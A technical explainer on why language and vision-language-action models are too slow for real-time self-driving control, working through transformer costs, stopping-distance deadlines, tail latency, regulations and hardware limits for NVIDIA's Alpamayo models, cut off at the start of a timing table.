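# Why large language models are too slow to drive a car in real time, and how autonomous-vehicle teams adapt transformers

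## Self-driving software, transformers and language models

A self-driving car's onboard computer turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into steering, acceleration and braking. It has to do this in real time, because the road may have changed by the time a late answer arrives. Over the past few years developers have rebuilt much of this software from transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some have also put language models into the car. An ordinary language model is too slow to steer the car. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, uses such models for hints about difficult scenes but judged them "too slow for real-time control" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Other teams have adapted similar models to run at close to the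 speed that driving requires.

### The driving loop

Self-driving software runs in a loop. Perception software works out what surrounds the car, prediction software estimates where other road users will go, and a planner chooses a trajectory, which is a path with timing. Control software then steers and brakes the car to follow the trajectory, and the loop repeats with new sensor data.

*Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) describes a typical design in which four perception tasks run side by side on the same sensor data: finding the car's own position, detecting objects, detecting lanes, and segmentation, which marks out areas such as open road. A fusion step merges the results. One planner uses the car's position to compute a route to the destination. A second planner takes the route and the merged scene, maps how undesirable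 it would be to drive through each nearby spot, and generates trajectories. The car's electronic control units carry out the resulting plan.

In 2022, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, ran this loop ten times a second, each time predicting the movements of other road users about eight seconds ahead (Wessling, 2022, *How Zoox robotaxis make predictions while on the road*). The car therefore drives only the first small piece of each plan before a newer plan replaces it. Ten cycles a second also suits the sensors. Lidar commonly delivers 10 to 20 scans a second, radar 10 to 30 readings and cameras 30 to 60 frames (*All You Need for Object Detection*, 2025). These streams do not arrive in step, so the software spends some time aligning them, which adds to latency, the time from the arrival of sensor data to the moment the output is ready. A much slower loop fails badly. In *SWIFT* (2026), researchers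 delayed the commands of a simulated car, which coped with a delay of 100 milliseconds but could barely drive with a delay of 1,000.

### Separate modules or one network

According to the open-source project Autoware, early driving systems used hand-coded algorithms for each stage, which were dependable in known scenarios but weak in unfamiliar ones. Developers later used neural networks for individual tasks. Waymo, for example, had one model for pedestrians, another for cars and another for traffic lights.

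Splitting the work this way loses information at every hand-over. A perception module might pass on a pedestrian as a box with a label, leaving out whether she is looking at her phone or holding up an arm to hail a taxi. Understanding AI's *How transformer-based networks are improving self-driving software* points out that such details would help to predict her next step. Later stages also amplify perception errors, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025).

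The alternative is a single network that turns sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. Engineers train it mainly on recordings of human driving, sometimes adding trial and error in simulation. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have taken this approach, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the company's older modular software was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

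Waymo disagrees, at least about pure end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that such systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in a high bar, which favours the company with the most driverless miles. But Elluswamy's remark about debugging partly supports Waymo's position, because engineers can test a module against its known job but can't test the inside of one large network in the same way.

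The two approaches overlap. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, in which error signals flow backwards through every part of the system, and that a system with separate modules can be trained this way too. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo's own system is trained this way. Timing depends on how much of the driving loop's work one model does. If a single network does everything, its latency is roughly the latency of the whole loop.

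### Attention and what it costs

Google researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a network for sequences such as sentences. It works on tokens, which can be pieces of text, patches of an image or coded numbers. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token on its own.

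In the attention step the network computes three new vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a token's query with the key of every token in the sequence to get one score per pair. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the token's new content is the weighted sum of all the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is

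Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √*d*) V.

In a driving scene, attention lets a patch showing a pair of feet use information from neighbouring patches showing a parked van. It also suits parallel hardware, because a layer links all positions in a fixed number of sequential steps, whereas older recurrent networks had to process the sequence one position at a time.

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) counts the multiplications in attention step by step. For *n* tokens, producing the queries, keys and values takes on the order of *n·d²* multiplications, where *d* is the length of each vector. Scoring takes *n²·d*, since there are *n²* pairs of tokens and each product runs over *d* numbers, and mixing the values takes another *n²·d*. The work of producing the queries, keys and values therefore grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the work of scoring and mixing grows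 with its square.

Each attention operation computes a million scores for 1,000 tokens and 16 million for 4,000, so four times the input means sixteen times the attention scores. The model's total work grows by less than that, because the rest of its computation grows only in proportion to the input length. For an ordinary transformer layer in training, *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives 12*n²d* operations for the part that grows with the square of the input length and 96*nd²* for everything else, where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is the width of the model. The ratio of the first to the second is *n*/(8*d*), and it stays the same when the trained model runs because both parts shrink by the same factor.

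With vectors of 4,096 numbers, the part of the work that grows with the square of the input length adds about 3 per cent to the rest at 1,000 tokens and 12 per cent at 4,000, and total work rises roughly 4.4 times. In a smaller network with vectors of 1,024 numbers, which is more likely to fit in a car, the additions are 12 and 49 per cent and the total rises about 5.3 times. The squared part exceeds the rest only beyond 8*d* tokens, where *d* is the vector length, or some 33,000 tokens for the larger network. For inputs of a few thousand tokens, the work that grows in proportion to the number of tokens therefore matters more than the squared part.

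### Transformers that are not language models

Most current driving software contains transformers, most of which do not process text. Waymo's researchers have used them since at least 2023 to predict how traffic will move, reasoning that road users respond to one another much as speakers in a conversation do. These transformers output tokens that represent movements, such as a five-degree left turn or a small drop in speed. Waabi has published a single transformer that detects objects and predicts their paths.

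A large language model (LLM) is a very large transformer. Developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Its size is measured in parameters, the numbers set during training. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that, at two bytes per parameter, the 8 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3 8B take up 16 gigabytes and the 175 billion of OpenAI's GPT-3 take up 350. Both models are old, and the largest current ones reportedly have more than a trillion parameters.

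An LLM is slow because of the number of steps it takes multiplied by the size of the model that runs at each step. It is autoregressive, meaning that it writes one token at a time, each dependent on those before it. That alone cannot explain the slowness, because the transformers that Waymo tested for predicting and planning traffic movements in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) are autoregressive too. Waymo's results also give some reason to make driving models larger. In that study, which drew on about 500,000 hours of driving, performance improved steadily with more training computation, and the best use of additional computation was to grow the model 1.5 times as fast as the data.

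### Prefill, decoding and the key-value cache

An LLM generates a response in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens in one parallel pass, which also produces the first output token. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, and each takes another pass through the whole model.

In the simplest implementation, each of those passes would process the entire sequence again. A model that reads 4,000 tokens and writes 50 would process about 201,000 tokens over its 50 passes. To avoid this, the model stores each token's key and value vectors, which are all that later tokens need from it. With this key-value cache, the model processes 4,000 tokens in prefill and then one token in each of 49 short passes, or 4,049 in all.

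The cache's size in memory is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number, where a head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in each layer. For Llama 3 8B and 4,096 tokens, that is 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or 537 megabytes. The older Llama 2 7B needs 2.1 gigabytes for the same input, because its heads do not share keys and values.

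Prefill and decoding strain different parts of the hardware. During prefill the processor loads each parameter once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed sets the pace. During decoding it loads every parameter to produce a single token, then loads them all again for the next one. The arithmetic units mostly wait, and the limit is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from its memory. This gives a floor for the time per token:

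time per token ≥ (size of parameters + size of cache) / memory bandwidth.

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* calculates the minimum time per token for Llama 2 13B with 8,192 tokens in its cache. The parameters take up 26 gigabytes and the cache 6.7. Eight of Google's TPU v5e data-centre chips together read about 6.5 terabytes per second, so each token takes at least 5 milliseconds. A 100-token explanation would need at least half a second, not counting prefill, on hardware that no car carries. More chips or faster memory would reduce this minimum, but the model would still have to generate the tokens one after another. The number of tokens also varies with the scene, which is why Understanding AI describes the response times of such models as both long and unpredictable.

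### Models that take images and put out movements

A vision-language model, or VLM, is a language model that also takes images as input. A vision encoder, usually a transformer, turns each image into tokens, which the language model processes together with the text. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, extends a VLM to output actions. Hu and colleagues write it as *a* = H(F(*x*)), where F is the VLM, *x* is its input (images, text and the car's own state), H is an "action head", and *a* is the resulting action. Some heads generate the action as tokens, the way a language model generates text. Others compute the path directly, pick one from a set of candidates, or start with random noise and refine it into a path.

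Google DeepMind's RT-2, released in 2023, brought the term "vision-language-action model" into wide use. Its developers further trained a model that had learned from web images and text, using recorded robot movements, so that it could produce coded instructions for the robot's joints. When told to move a banana to Germany, the robot set it on the German flag, although its movement training had probably included no flags. In 2024 Wayve applied the approach to driving with LINGO-2, which produces steering and pedal commands and answers a passenger's questions in English.

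*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a later VLA from NVIDIA. The model takes in images from several cameras and moments as tokens, along with the car's recent motion and any instructions. It writes a short piece of reasoning about the scene and uses it to produce a trajectory of 64 points at ten per second, each with two coordinates and a heading. Writing the trajectory as text, at one token per number, would take 192 tokens and so 192 passes through the model. NVIDIA's researchers call that method inefficient and use a separate decoder instead. Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA shrinks it to about 2 billion for the car, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

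### Why put a language model in a car

Teams adapt VLMs for driving because no company can record enough examples of every rare event to train a driving network on them directly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a vehicle on fire on the road ahead. If the lanes beside it were clear, software that looks only for free space would drive past, because it lacks the general knowledge that one does not drive close to a burning car. A VLM has that knowledge from the text and images of its original training, and in Waymo's system it contributes a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn round. A police officer directing traffic by hand around a crash poses a similar problem.

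Some evidence suggests that the knowledge carries over. NVIDIA's model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately on challenging cases than a version that produced only trajectories, and left the road 35 per cent less often in simulation. NVIDIA made these comparisons against its own baseline, so they are better evidence of the value of reasoning within one design than of how language models compare with the best specialised software. VLMs are also well known to misjudge where objects are, overlook them, or report objects that do not exist.

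Scenes that require general knowledge mostly don't require a fast reaction. A burning car is usually visible from a distance, so taking a second or two to interpret it does little harm. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, gives the opposite example of an object that appears from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter" and general knowledge adds almost nothing. A car has to handle both kinds of scene, and it cannot predict which it will face in the next tenth of a second.

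## Setting the time limit from speed and stopping distance

A car stopping for an obstacle keeps moving at full speed while its software and brakes react, then slows down. Its speed and brakes determine how far it travels while slowing. The remaining distance to the obstacle sets the deadline by which the software must produce an output for the car to stay safe.

### Reaction time and the road it uses up

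The car's reaction time runs from a change on the road to the moment the brakes act:

reaction time = wait for the next frame + processing time + brake delay.

A frame is one reading from a sensor, such as a camera image or a lidar scan. Sensors record the road only at intervals, so if a child steps out just after one frame, the software has no information about her until the next frame.

A slow model lengthens both the wait before a new frame is processed and the processing itself. Suppose a model takes 0.3 seconds per frame and starts a new frame only after finishing the last. If a child steps into the road just after the model has started on a frame, it spends 0.3 seconds on a plan that leaves her out and another 0.3 on one that includes her. The reaction takes nearly twice the model's latency in this case, and one and a half times on average, not counting brake delay. Engineers can shorten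 the wait by pipelining, in which the hardware starts on a new frame while still finishing earlier ones. Pipelining doesn't shorten the processing time, so a car that produces ten plans a second may still be acting on data that is 0.3 seconds old.

In a reaction time *t*, a car at speed *v* covers *v·t*. Braking at rate *a* then takes a further *v*²/(2*a*). To stop within a distance *D*, the car needs

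*t* ≤ (*D* − *v*²/(2*a*)) / *v*.

If hard braking slows a car by 7 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) needs 13.8 metres to stop. With an obstacle 20 metres ahead, the car covers the other 6.2 metres in about 0.45 seconds, and everything that happens before the brakes act has to fit into that time. The car travels 1.4 metres during a delay of 0.1 seconds. A 100-token explanation takes half a second even on eight data-centre chips. With a somewhat longer delay of 0.717 seconds, the car travels 10 metres before it starts braking and hits the obstacle at about 26 km/h.

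The same calculation for other speeds and distances, again with braking at 7 m/s², gives very different limits:

| Speed | Obstacle ahead | Braking distance | Time left to react | Outcome if the reaction takes 0.717 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 20 m | 5.0 m | 1.80 s | stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 20 m | 13.8 m | 0.45 s | hits at 26 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 20 m | 19.8 m | 0.01 s | hits at 46 km/h |
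| 120 km/h | 100 m | 79.4 m | 0.62 s | hits at 24 km/h |
| 120 km/h | 90 m | 79.4 m | 0.32 s | hits at 49 km/h |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that detects an obstacle 20 metres ahead can stop easily from 30 km/h but only barely from 60 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. A motorway can allow more time to react than a city street if the obstacle comes into view far enough away. But at 120 km/h the car travels 3.3 metres every tenth of a second, and detecting the obstacle ten metres later halves the time left to react.

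If a car braking at a constant deceleration *a* needs *s* metres more than it has, it will hit the obstacle at a speed of √(2*as*), whatever speed it started from. At 7 m/s², a car that is one metre short hits at 13 km/h and one that is four metres short hits at 27 km/h, so the first metre adds as much impact speed as the next three.

The model's time budget, the part of the reaction time it may use, is well under 0.45 seconds. Brakes need time to reach full force, and the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles put this at 0.3 seconds for most cars. If the force builds up evenly, the car needs about as much extra road as if it had braked fully 0.15 seconds late. *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) also reports about 1 millisecond for the command to cross the car's internal network and 19 for the mechanical parts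 to start responding. That leaves roughly 0.28 seconds for waiting and processing. Software that handles one frame at a time must finish each within half of that, 0.14 seconds, because a new frame may have to wait for the previous one to finish. The model has to share those 0.14 seconds with sensor processing and control.

These figures assume a dry road and good brakes. With braking at 6 m/s², the rate in the EU rules, the 0.45 seconds falls to 0.28 seconds before any of these subtractions.

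### Human reactions and the 100-millisecond target

A common target for processing time is 100 milliseconds. One well-known source is a 2018 paper by Lin, Zhang and colleagues, *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, which described the requirement as "still largely undefined" and derived one from human reaction times. Drivers take about 600 milliseconds to react to an interruption they partly expect and 850 to one they don't. Their physical responses take longer, at 0.96 seconds to release the accelerator, 1.64 to begin steering away and 2.2 to reach maximum braking. The fastest possible human action takes 100 to 150 milliseconds. Since a self-driving car should react faster than a person, the researchers concluded that it should process a scene within 100 milliseconds and do so at least once every 100 milliseconds. They noted that the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye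 and the online school Udacity, which had built a self-driving car, used similar figures.

The argument for this target is loose. It takes the limit from the fastest possible human action, whereas ordinary drivers are six to eight times slower. It also compares processing time alone with a complete human reaction. A system that meets both parts of the target may still take 200 milliseconds to respond, because an event can happen just after one frame and not be captured until the next. But 200 milliseconds is within the 0.28 seconds derived above for a car at 50 km/h with 20 metres to spare, so the target is reasonable for city driving, though not a strict limit.

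Whether a language model is too slow to drive depends on whether the car is supposed to match human drivers or to avoid crashes that they could not. In the 50 km/h example, a surprised driver who needs 0.85 seconds to react hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h. Software that needs 0.717 seconds is roughly as quick as a person, and it also hits the obstacle, though at a lower speed.

### Averages and slow frames

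Lin and colleagues judged systems by tail latency, the latency of the slowest cases, because a late answer counts as a failure however fast the others were. They recommended using the 99.99th percentile, which only one frame in 10,000 exceeds. To test this, they built a driving system from leading public algorithms for detecting objects, tracking them and locating the car, and timed it on recorded driving.

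On a 16-core server processor, the algorithm that locates the car took 41 milliseconds on average but 294 at the 99.99th percentile. A graphics chip cut these times to 20 and 54 milliseconds. The algorithm matches the camera image to a stored map and searches a wider area when the match fails, which probably explains some of the slow frames. With this algorithm on the ordinary processor and the other two on graphics chips, the system met the 100-millisecond target on average but exceeded it on the slowest frames. The best combination of chips cut the whole system's tail latency from 9.1 seconds to 16 milliseconds.

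At ten frames a second, a system that met its time limit on 99 per cent of frames would miss it about every ten seconds. Even at 99.99 per cent, it would miss the limit three or four times an hour, so the car also needs a safe way to proceed when an answer is late.

Yu and colleagues showed what a slow frame means on the road. They worked at PerceptIn, a company that had run small self-driving pods and shuttles for more than 200,000 miles at tourist sites, an industrial park and a university campus. Their requirement is the stopping formula with the delays written out:

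(*T*comp + *T*data + *T*mech) × *v* + ½ *a T*stop² ≤ *D*,

where *T*comp is computing time, *T*data the time to send the command, *T*mech the time for the mechanical parts to start reacting, and *T*stop the time spent braking, which equals *v*/*a*. The vehicles typically travelled at 5.6 metres per second, about 20 km/h, and braked at 4 m/s², which gives a braking distance of about 4 metres. With the average computing time of 164 milliseconds, a vehicle could avoid anything it detected at least 5 metres away. With the worst, 740 milliseconds, it needed 8.3. An obstacle that first appears 7 metres ahead is therefore harmless on a typical frame and a collision on the slowest one.

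Almost half of the computing time went on sensing, which means capturing and handling sensor data before interpreting it. This time is easy to overlook when a developer quotes only the model's speed. PerceptIn also let radar and sonar stop the vehicle without going through the main computer, which worked for objects as close as 4.1 metres.

### Deadlines that change with the scene

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, object to judging safety by any single latency figure, including the 99.99th percentile. They recorded three months of road tests by Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, covering more than 200 hours and 2,000 miles. For every frame, they logged how long each piece of software took and what surrounded the car.

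The lidar software had more data to process when obstacles were close, densely packed and spread out in front of the car, because they reflected more laser pulses. Latency therefore typically peaked in heavy traffic and near-accidents, when the car had the least time to spare. Percentiles give a slow frame in a crowded junction the same weight as one on an empty road, so they understate the danger of the frame in the junction.

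Delays also accumulated when the lidar software took longer than 100 milliseconds, the interval between scans. Each late scan then held up the next one and all the software waiting for the result, so the response time of the whole system rose much more steeply than the lidar delay.

In one case, a white SUV crossed a junction at high speed as the Pony.ai car was about to enter it. The software recognised the SUV within one lidar interval, and the car braked hard. The researchers judged that the car would have crashed if its perception had been slightly slower, or if it had been travelling faster or had weaker brakes.

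In place of a fixed limit they propose a "safety score" that compares the response time *t* for each frame with a window θ. The window is roughly the time before the gap to another vehicle becomes too small if neither vehicle responds. The score is

*k* [α(θ² − *t*²) + β(θ − *t*)],

where α and β depend on the speeds and accelerations of the two vehicles. The factor *k* takes one value when the answer arrives inside the window and a larger one, chosen by the developer, when it arrives late. In the road tests most emergencies happened when *t* exceeded θ, and answering still faster inside the window added little safety. The researchers therefore recommend that computing power go first to frames at risk of being late.

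The objection holds for the time limits in the table above, which range from a hundredth of a second to nearly two seconds. Engineers still need a fixed number because they have to choose a computer before they know which scenes it will face. They can design for the deadline of the hardest scene the car is meant to handle. The safety score also has a weakness, because developers choose its reward and penalty from experience and two companies could score the same drive differently.

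A car can also extend its deadline by slowing down. If it can see only 20 metres ahead, brakes at 7 m/s² and reacts in 0.2 seconds, it can travel at about 55 km/h and still stop in time. The safe speed falls to 45 km/h with a reaction time of 0.717 seconds, and to 33 km/h with 1.5 seconds. A slow model can therefore drive safely at a low enough speed, as PerceptIn's vehicles did with a worst-case delay of 740 milliseconds, but it would hold up traffic on many ordinary roads.

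### The one-second pause in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the recorded data that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. At that speed, the car could still have stopped by braking at 7 m/s² when it was about 1.6 seconds away from her, so the software had about four seconds to decide.

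The software switched several times between classifying the woman as a vehicle and as an unknown object, then classified her as a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It recognised that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding to an emergency. During this "action suppression", the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator was supposed to take over. Uber worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. The operator had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. When the second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software judged that it could no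 longer avoid the collision. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake fully just to soften a crash. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

The car travelled nearly 19 metres during the pause. If the brakes had started to act 1.2 seconds before impact and reached 7 m/s² within 0.3 seconds, the car would have struck her at about 36 km/h, by the same arithmetic as before. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching full force would have taken 1.4 seconds. After the crash, the company changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable.

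Stopping distance depends on reaction time, which includes every rule and check between the first sight of a hazard and braking, as well as computing time. At ten frames a second, software that waits for three consecutive frames to agree before it acts adds 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres at 50 km/h, however fast the model runs.

### Response times in regulation

The EU rules of 2022 include an explicit reaction time. For a road user who moves into the automated car's lane, they assume that the car needs 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking, 0.3 seconds to reach full force, and brakes at 6 m/s². The car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is above a threshold. The published thresholds match the formula

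*v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where *v* is the closing speed, β the braking rate, ρ the 0.1 seconds and τ the 0.3. At 50 km/h the threshold is 1.41 seconds, or 19.5 metres, almost exactly the example at the start of this section. The limits are looser for vehicles with standing passengers, who would fall if the vehicle braked hard.

The legal limit of 0.1 seconds is as long as the 100-millisecond target, but its clock starts later, when the other road user is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. The requirement also applies only if that road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Software that recognised the movement at once could therefore take up to about 0.8 seconds to respond and still comply. In practice, the start of a lane change or a step towards the kerb is ambiguous, so software that slow would have to brake on weak evidence or miss the limit. UN Regulation 157 on automated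 lane keeping, as reproduced by Lexploria, has the same 0.72-second condition.

For a pedestrian or cyclist who emerges from behind an obstruction, the EU rules require only that the car cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. At 50 km/h and 7 m/s², that takes 8.8 metres of braking. The car therefore has 0.8 seconds to react if the person appears 20 metres ahead, and 0.23 seconds if they appear 12 metres ahead. The rules give human drivers much more time. When an automated car turns across other traffic, it must leave enough room for approaching drivers to react within 1.5 seconds and brake at no more than 3 m/s². The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026.

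In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One applies in countries that approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, which opened a six-month period for objections. The other is a global technical regulation that each country has to bring into its own law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains for the United States.

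Both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough) and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The central standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

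How manufacturers should turn that standard into seconds is still under discussion. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the human benchmark. They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly. A reference driver with a reaction time of 0.85 seconds would give a slow planner far more time than the EU's 0.1 seconds, so whether a model counts as fast enough may depend largely on which driver the manufacturer chooses.

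## Measuring how long a language-model driver takes

At 50 km/h, with an obstacle 20 metres ahead, software that processes one frame at a time has about 0.14 seconds per frame. Whether a vision-language-action model (VLA) can run in that time depends on how much arithmetic it does, how many bytes it reads from memory and how often it repeats both. Engineers can use these quantities and the computer's data sheet to calculate a minimum time before they run the model. They can then time the model to see how much longer it takes.

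### Four stages from camera image to path

*FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a VLA that reasons in words into encoding, prefill, decoding and trajectory generation, and times each stage on Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1. The model has a vision-language backbone of 8.2 billion parameters and a 2.3-billion-parameter "action expert" that generates the trajectory (NVIDIA, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B*, 2026).

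Alpamayo 1.5's vision encoder processes 16 images for every plan, the four latest from each of four cameras. It works on all the patches of an image in parallel, so its speed depends mostly on how fast the hardware does arithmetic. The amount of computation grows with the number and resolution of the images.

In prefill, the backbone processes the image tokens, the text and the car's recent motion, which together run to thousands of tokens. Arithmetic speed normally limits this stage too, but *SPAD* (2025), a design study for language-model chips, found exceptions for very short and very long inputs. The processor reuses each parameter too few times to keep its arithmetic units busy when the input is only 64 tokens, while the growing number of attention scores strains the memory when the input is very long.

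During decoding, the backbone generates a short piece of reasoning about the car's state, nearby obstacles and the planned manoeuvre, averaging about 16 tokens in Alpamayo 1.5. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of this step, as in any language model.

Alpamayo's action expert generates the trajectory by flow matching, which turns random noise into a whole path in a few steps. The software starts with random values for the acceleration and curvature at each of 64 points in time. The network looks at these values and at the backbone's results and computes a "velocity", the direction and amount by which the values should change to become a plausible path. With eight equal steps, the software updates the path *x* by the rule

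*x* ← *x* + *v*/8,

and then asks the network for a new velocity *v*. Each step is a full pass through the action expert. It handles few tokens per pass, so the time goes mainly on reading parameters, as in decoding. The developer fixes the number of steps in advance, whereas the length of the reasoning depends on the scene.

The latency of the model is then roughly

encoding + prefill + *n* × (time per token) + *k* × (time per step),

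where *n* is the number of reasoning tokens and *k* the number of flow-matching steps. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes Alpamayo-R1 and another driving model, AutoVLA, in the same way, as a cost per token times the number of tokens plus the cost of the trajectory.

### The minimum time a computer allows

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, estimate the minimum time for a stage with the roofline model, a standard tool of computer engineering. If a stage needs *F* arithmetic operations and has to read *W* bytes of parameters, then

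time ≥ max(*F*/*P*, *W*/*B*),

where *P* is the highest number of operations per second that the processor can reach and *B* is the memory bandwidth. A processor can calculate and read at the same time, so the slower activity alone sets the minimum.

Jetson Thor, the robotics version of the Thor computer that NVIDIA sells for cars, performs up to 258 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 273 gigabytes per second from memory. Alpamayo's backbone has 8.2 billion parameters, which take up 16.4 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. The processor reads all of them for every token, which takes 60 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 16.4 billion operations, which Thor could finish in 0.06 milliseconds. Because reading the parameters takes so much longer than the arithmetic, a processor with ten times the arithmetic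 speed would generate tokens no faster.

Prefill produces the first token, so a 16-token reasoning text needs 15 more passes and at least 0.9 seconds. A key-value cache as large as the one calculated earlier for Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, would add about 3 per cent to each pass.

Engineers can also turn the calculation round and ask how many tokens fit into a given time:

tokens ≤ time × memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

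In 0.14 seconds Thor could produce two tokens with this backbone, if it did nothing else.

Prefill of a long input is limited mainly by arithmetic. An input of 3,000 tokens requires about 49 trillion operations, 3,000 times as many as one token, but the processor still has to read the parameters only once. On Thor, the arithmetic takes at least 0.19 seconds and the reading at least 0.06. The two times are equal at about 945 tokens, so for shorter inputs, memory speed is the main limit on prefill too.

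The table compares the minimum time for the two stages limited by memory bandwidth, on Thor and on the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card whose memory delivers about 1,790 gigabytes per second.

| Work | Bytes read | Minimum on Jetson Thor | Minimum on RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reasoning token | 16.4 GB | 60 ms | 9 ms |
| 15 tokens after prefill | 246 GB | 901 ms | 137 ms |
| One flow-matching step | 4.6 GB | 17 ms | 2.6 ms |
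| Eight flow-matching steps | 37 GB | 135 ms | 21 ms |

Even on the workstation card, a 16-token text would take nearly all of the 0.14 seconds, leaving the model almost no time to encode an image or draw a path.

Chatbot providers face the same limit but can partly offset it by serving many users at once. Patel and Singh explain that when a processor handles requests in a batch, it loads each parameter once and uses it for several tokens. This raises the total number of tokens per second but doesn't shorten any one user's wait. A car has only one scene to process, so it gains little from batching.

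### Checking the minimum against measured token rates

Li and colleagues measured 56.4 tokens per second for Alpamayo 1.5 on the RTX PRO 6000, or 17.7 milliseconds per token, nearly twice the minimum of 9 milliseconds. After they reorganised the software without changing the model's computation, the rate rose to 89.5 tokens per second, or 11.2 milliseconds per token, about a fifth above the minimum. The simple calculation therefore predicts decoding speed quite well once the software is efficient. About half of the original 17.7 milliseconds was avoidable delay, and the rest was the time needed for reading.

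The avoidable part is largely time the graphics chip spends idle between kernels, the small programs that the main processor sends it. Each pass through the model takes hundreds of them. *AUGUstus* (2026), which describes another driving VLA, reports about 3,700 kernel launches for a single input. Recording the sequence once and letting the graphics chip replay it on its own cut the time for the language-model part from 92 to 33 milliseconds on an H800, a data-centre chip.

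*VFlash* (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters, half the size of Alpamayo's backbone, took 35 to 39 milliseconds per token on Thor itself. That is a fifth to a third longer than the minimum of 29 milliseconds at 16 bits per parameter. If Alpamayo's backbone had the same overhead, its 15 passes would take 1.1 to 1.2 seconds on Thor.

On the H100, a data-centre chip whose memory is about twelve times as fast as Thor's, the same 4-billion-parameter model took 4.7 to 6.0 milliseconds per token, about 2 to 2.5 times the minimum of 2.4. A fixed delay for launching kernels would explain the difference, because it matters more when reading from memory takes less time. Faster memory therefore speeds up the model less than its specifications suggest, unless the software improves too.

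A measured rate above the limit also shows something about how developers ran the model. *VERDI* (Feng, Mei and colleagues, 2025) cites 44.5 tokens per second for a 4-billion-parameter model on Orin X, NVIDIA's previous car chip. The chip's memory reads about 205 gigabytes per second, enough for only about 26 passes per second through the 8 gigabytes that the parameters occupy at 16 bits each. The developers must have stored the parameters in fewer bits or used a method that produces more than one token per pass. Such figures are hard to compare without the number of bits and the decoding method.

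### Where Alpamayo 1.5 spends its time

Li and colleagues timed the original version of Alpamayo 1.5 on the workstation card, with one trajectory per plan:

| Stage | Repetitions | Time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
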